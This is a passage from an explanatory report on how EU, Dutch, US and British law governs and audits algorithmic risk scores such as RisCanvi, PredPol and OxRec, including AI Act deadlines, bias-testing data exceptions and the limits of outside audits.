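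These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. RisCanvi would therefore probably have until 2030 if the Catalan government does not redesign it. A private lender could keep using an old credit score indefinitely without meeting the duties.

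Developers also lack detailed technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the official standards for high-risk systems has appeared, and it covers quality management. Until a data standard appears, companies have no official test for whether a dataset is "sufficiently representative".

To test for racial bias, auditors usually need data on people's race, which EU privacy law restricts. *Article 4a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets developers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendments extend this exception to organizations that use the systems.

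Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban does not cover forecasts about places, or tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime. Maps like PredPol's would therefore remain legal if they did not profile individuals, but the ban might cover a list like Chicago's, which scored people who were not suspected of a particular crime. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no regulator had announced any enforcement.

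Existing oversight can also catch bad data. An investigation found that OxRec, a reoffending score used about 44,000 times a year by the Dutch probation service, relied on outdated data and misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The Dutch justice ministry told the service to fix OxRec or stop using it.

In the US, the federal lending rule Regulation B lets lenders use age as a predictive factor only in a statistically sound scoring system. Developers must base the system on data about creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonable recent period, and lenders must revalidate it periodically. Selective labels make this difficult, because lenders have no repayment records for the applicants they refused.

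Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their work affects equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition software without taking reasonable steps to check it for racial or sex bias. The supplier had kept its training data confidential, but the judges held that this did not excuse the police from their duty.

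### Auditing without the data

Confidentiality often obstructs audits. Liu and colleagues report that vendors rarely disclose their inputs or methods, and that privacy concerns often keep personal records closed. Critics doubt that outsiders can reach sound conclusions without this information, because outsiders may test an old version of the system or mistake a real difference in risk for bias. RisCanvi's designer raised the first objection to Eticas's audit, and PredPol's chief executive raised the second to The Markup's. Outsiders also can't count people who never entered the data, so a favourable audit may give false reassurance.

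But some findings don't require the training data. The Markup could check PredPol's forecasts for Plainfield against reported crimes without knowing how the software produced its forecasts. The critics' objections are also less persuasive when the critic is a company that has the missing data and could publish the comparison itself.

A company can also run an auditor's analysis on its own records and share only the totals. The maker of the hospital risk score did something similar when it repeated Obermeyer's analysis. Sharing only totals protects privacy, but the auditor has to trust the company's account of whose records it included.

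Under the amended AI Act, national bodies that enforce fundamental rights can obtain documentation about a system through the authority that supervises it. That authority must request the documents from the developer if necessary. Journalists and university researchers, who did much of the auditing of COMPAS and PredPol, do not have this power.
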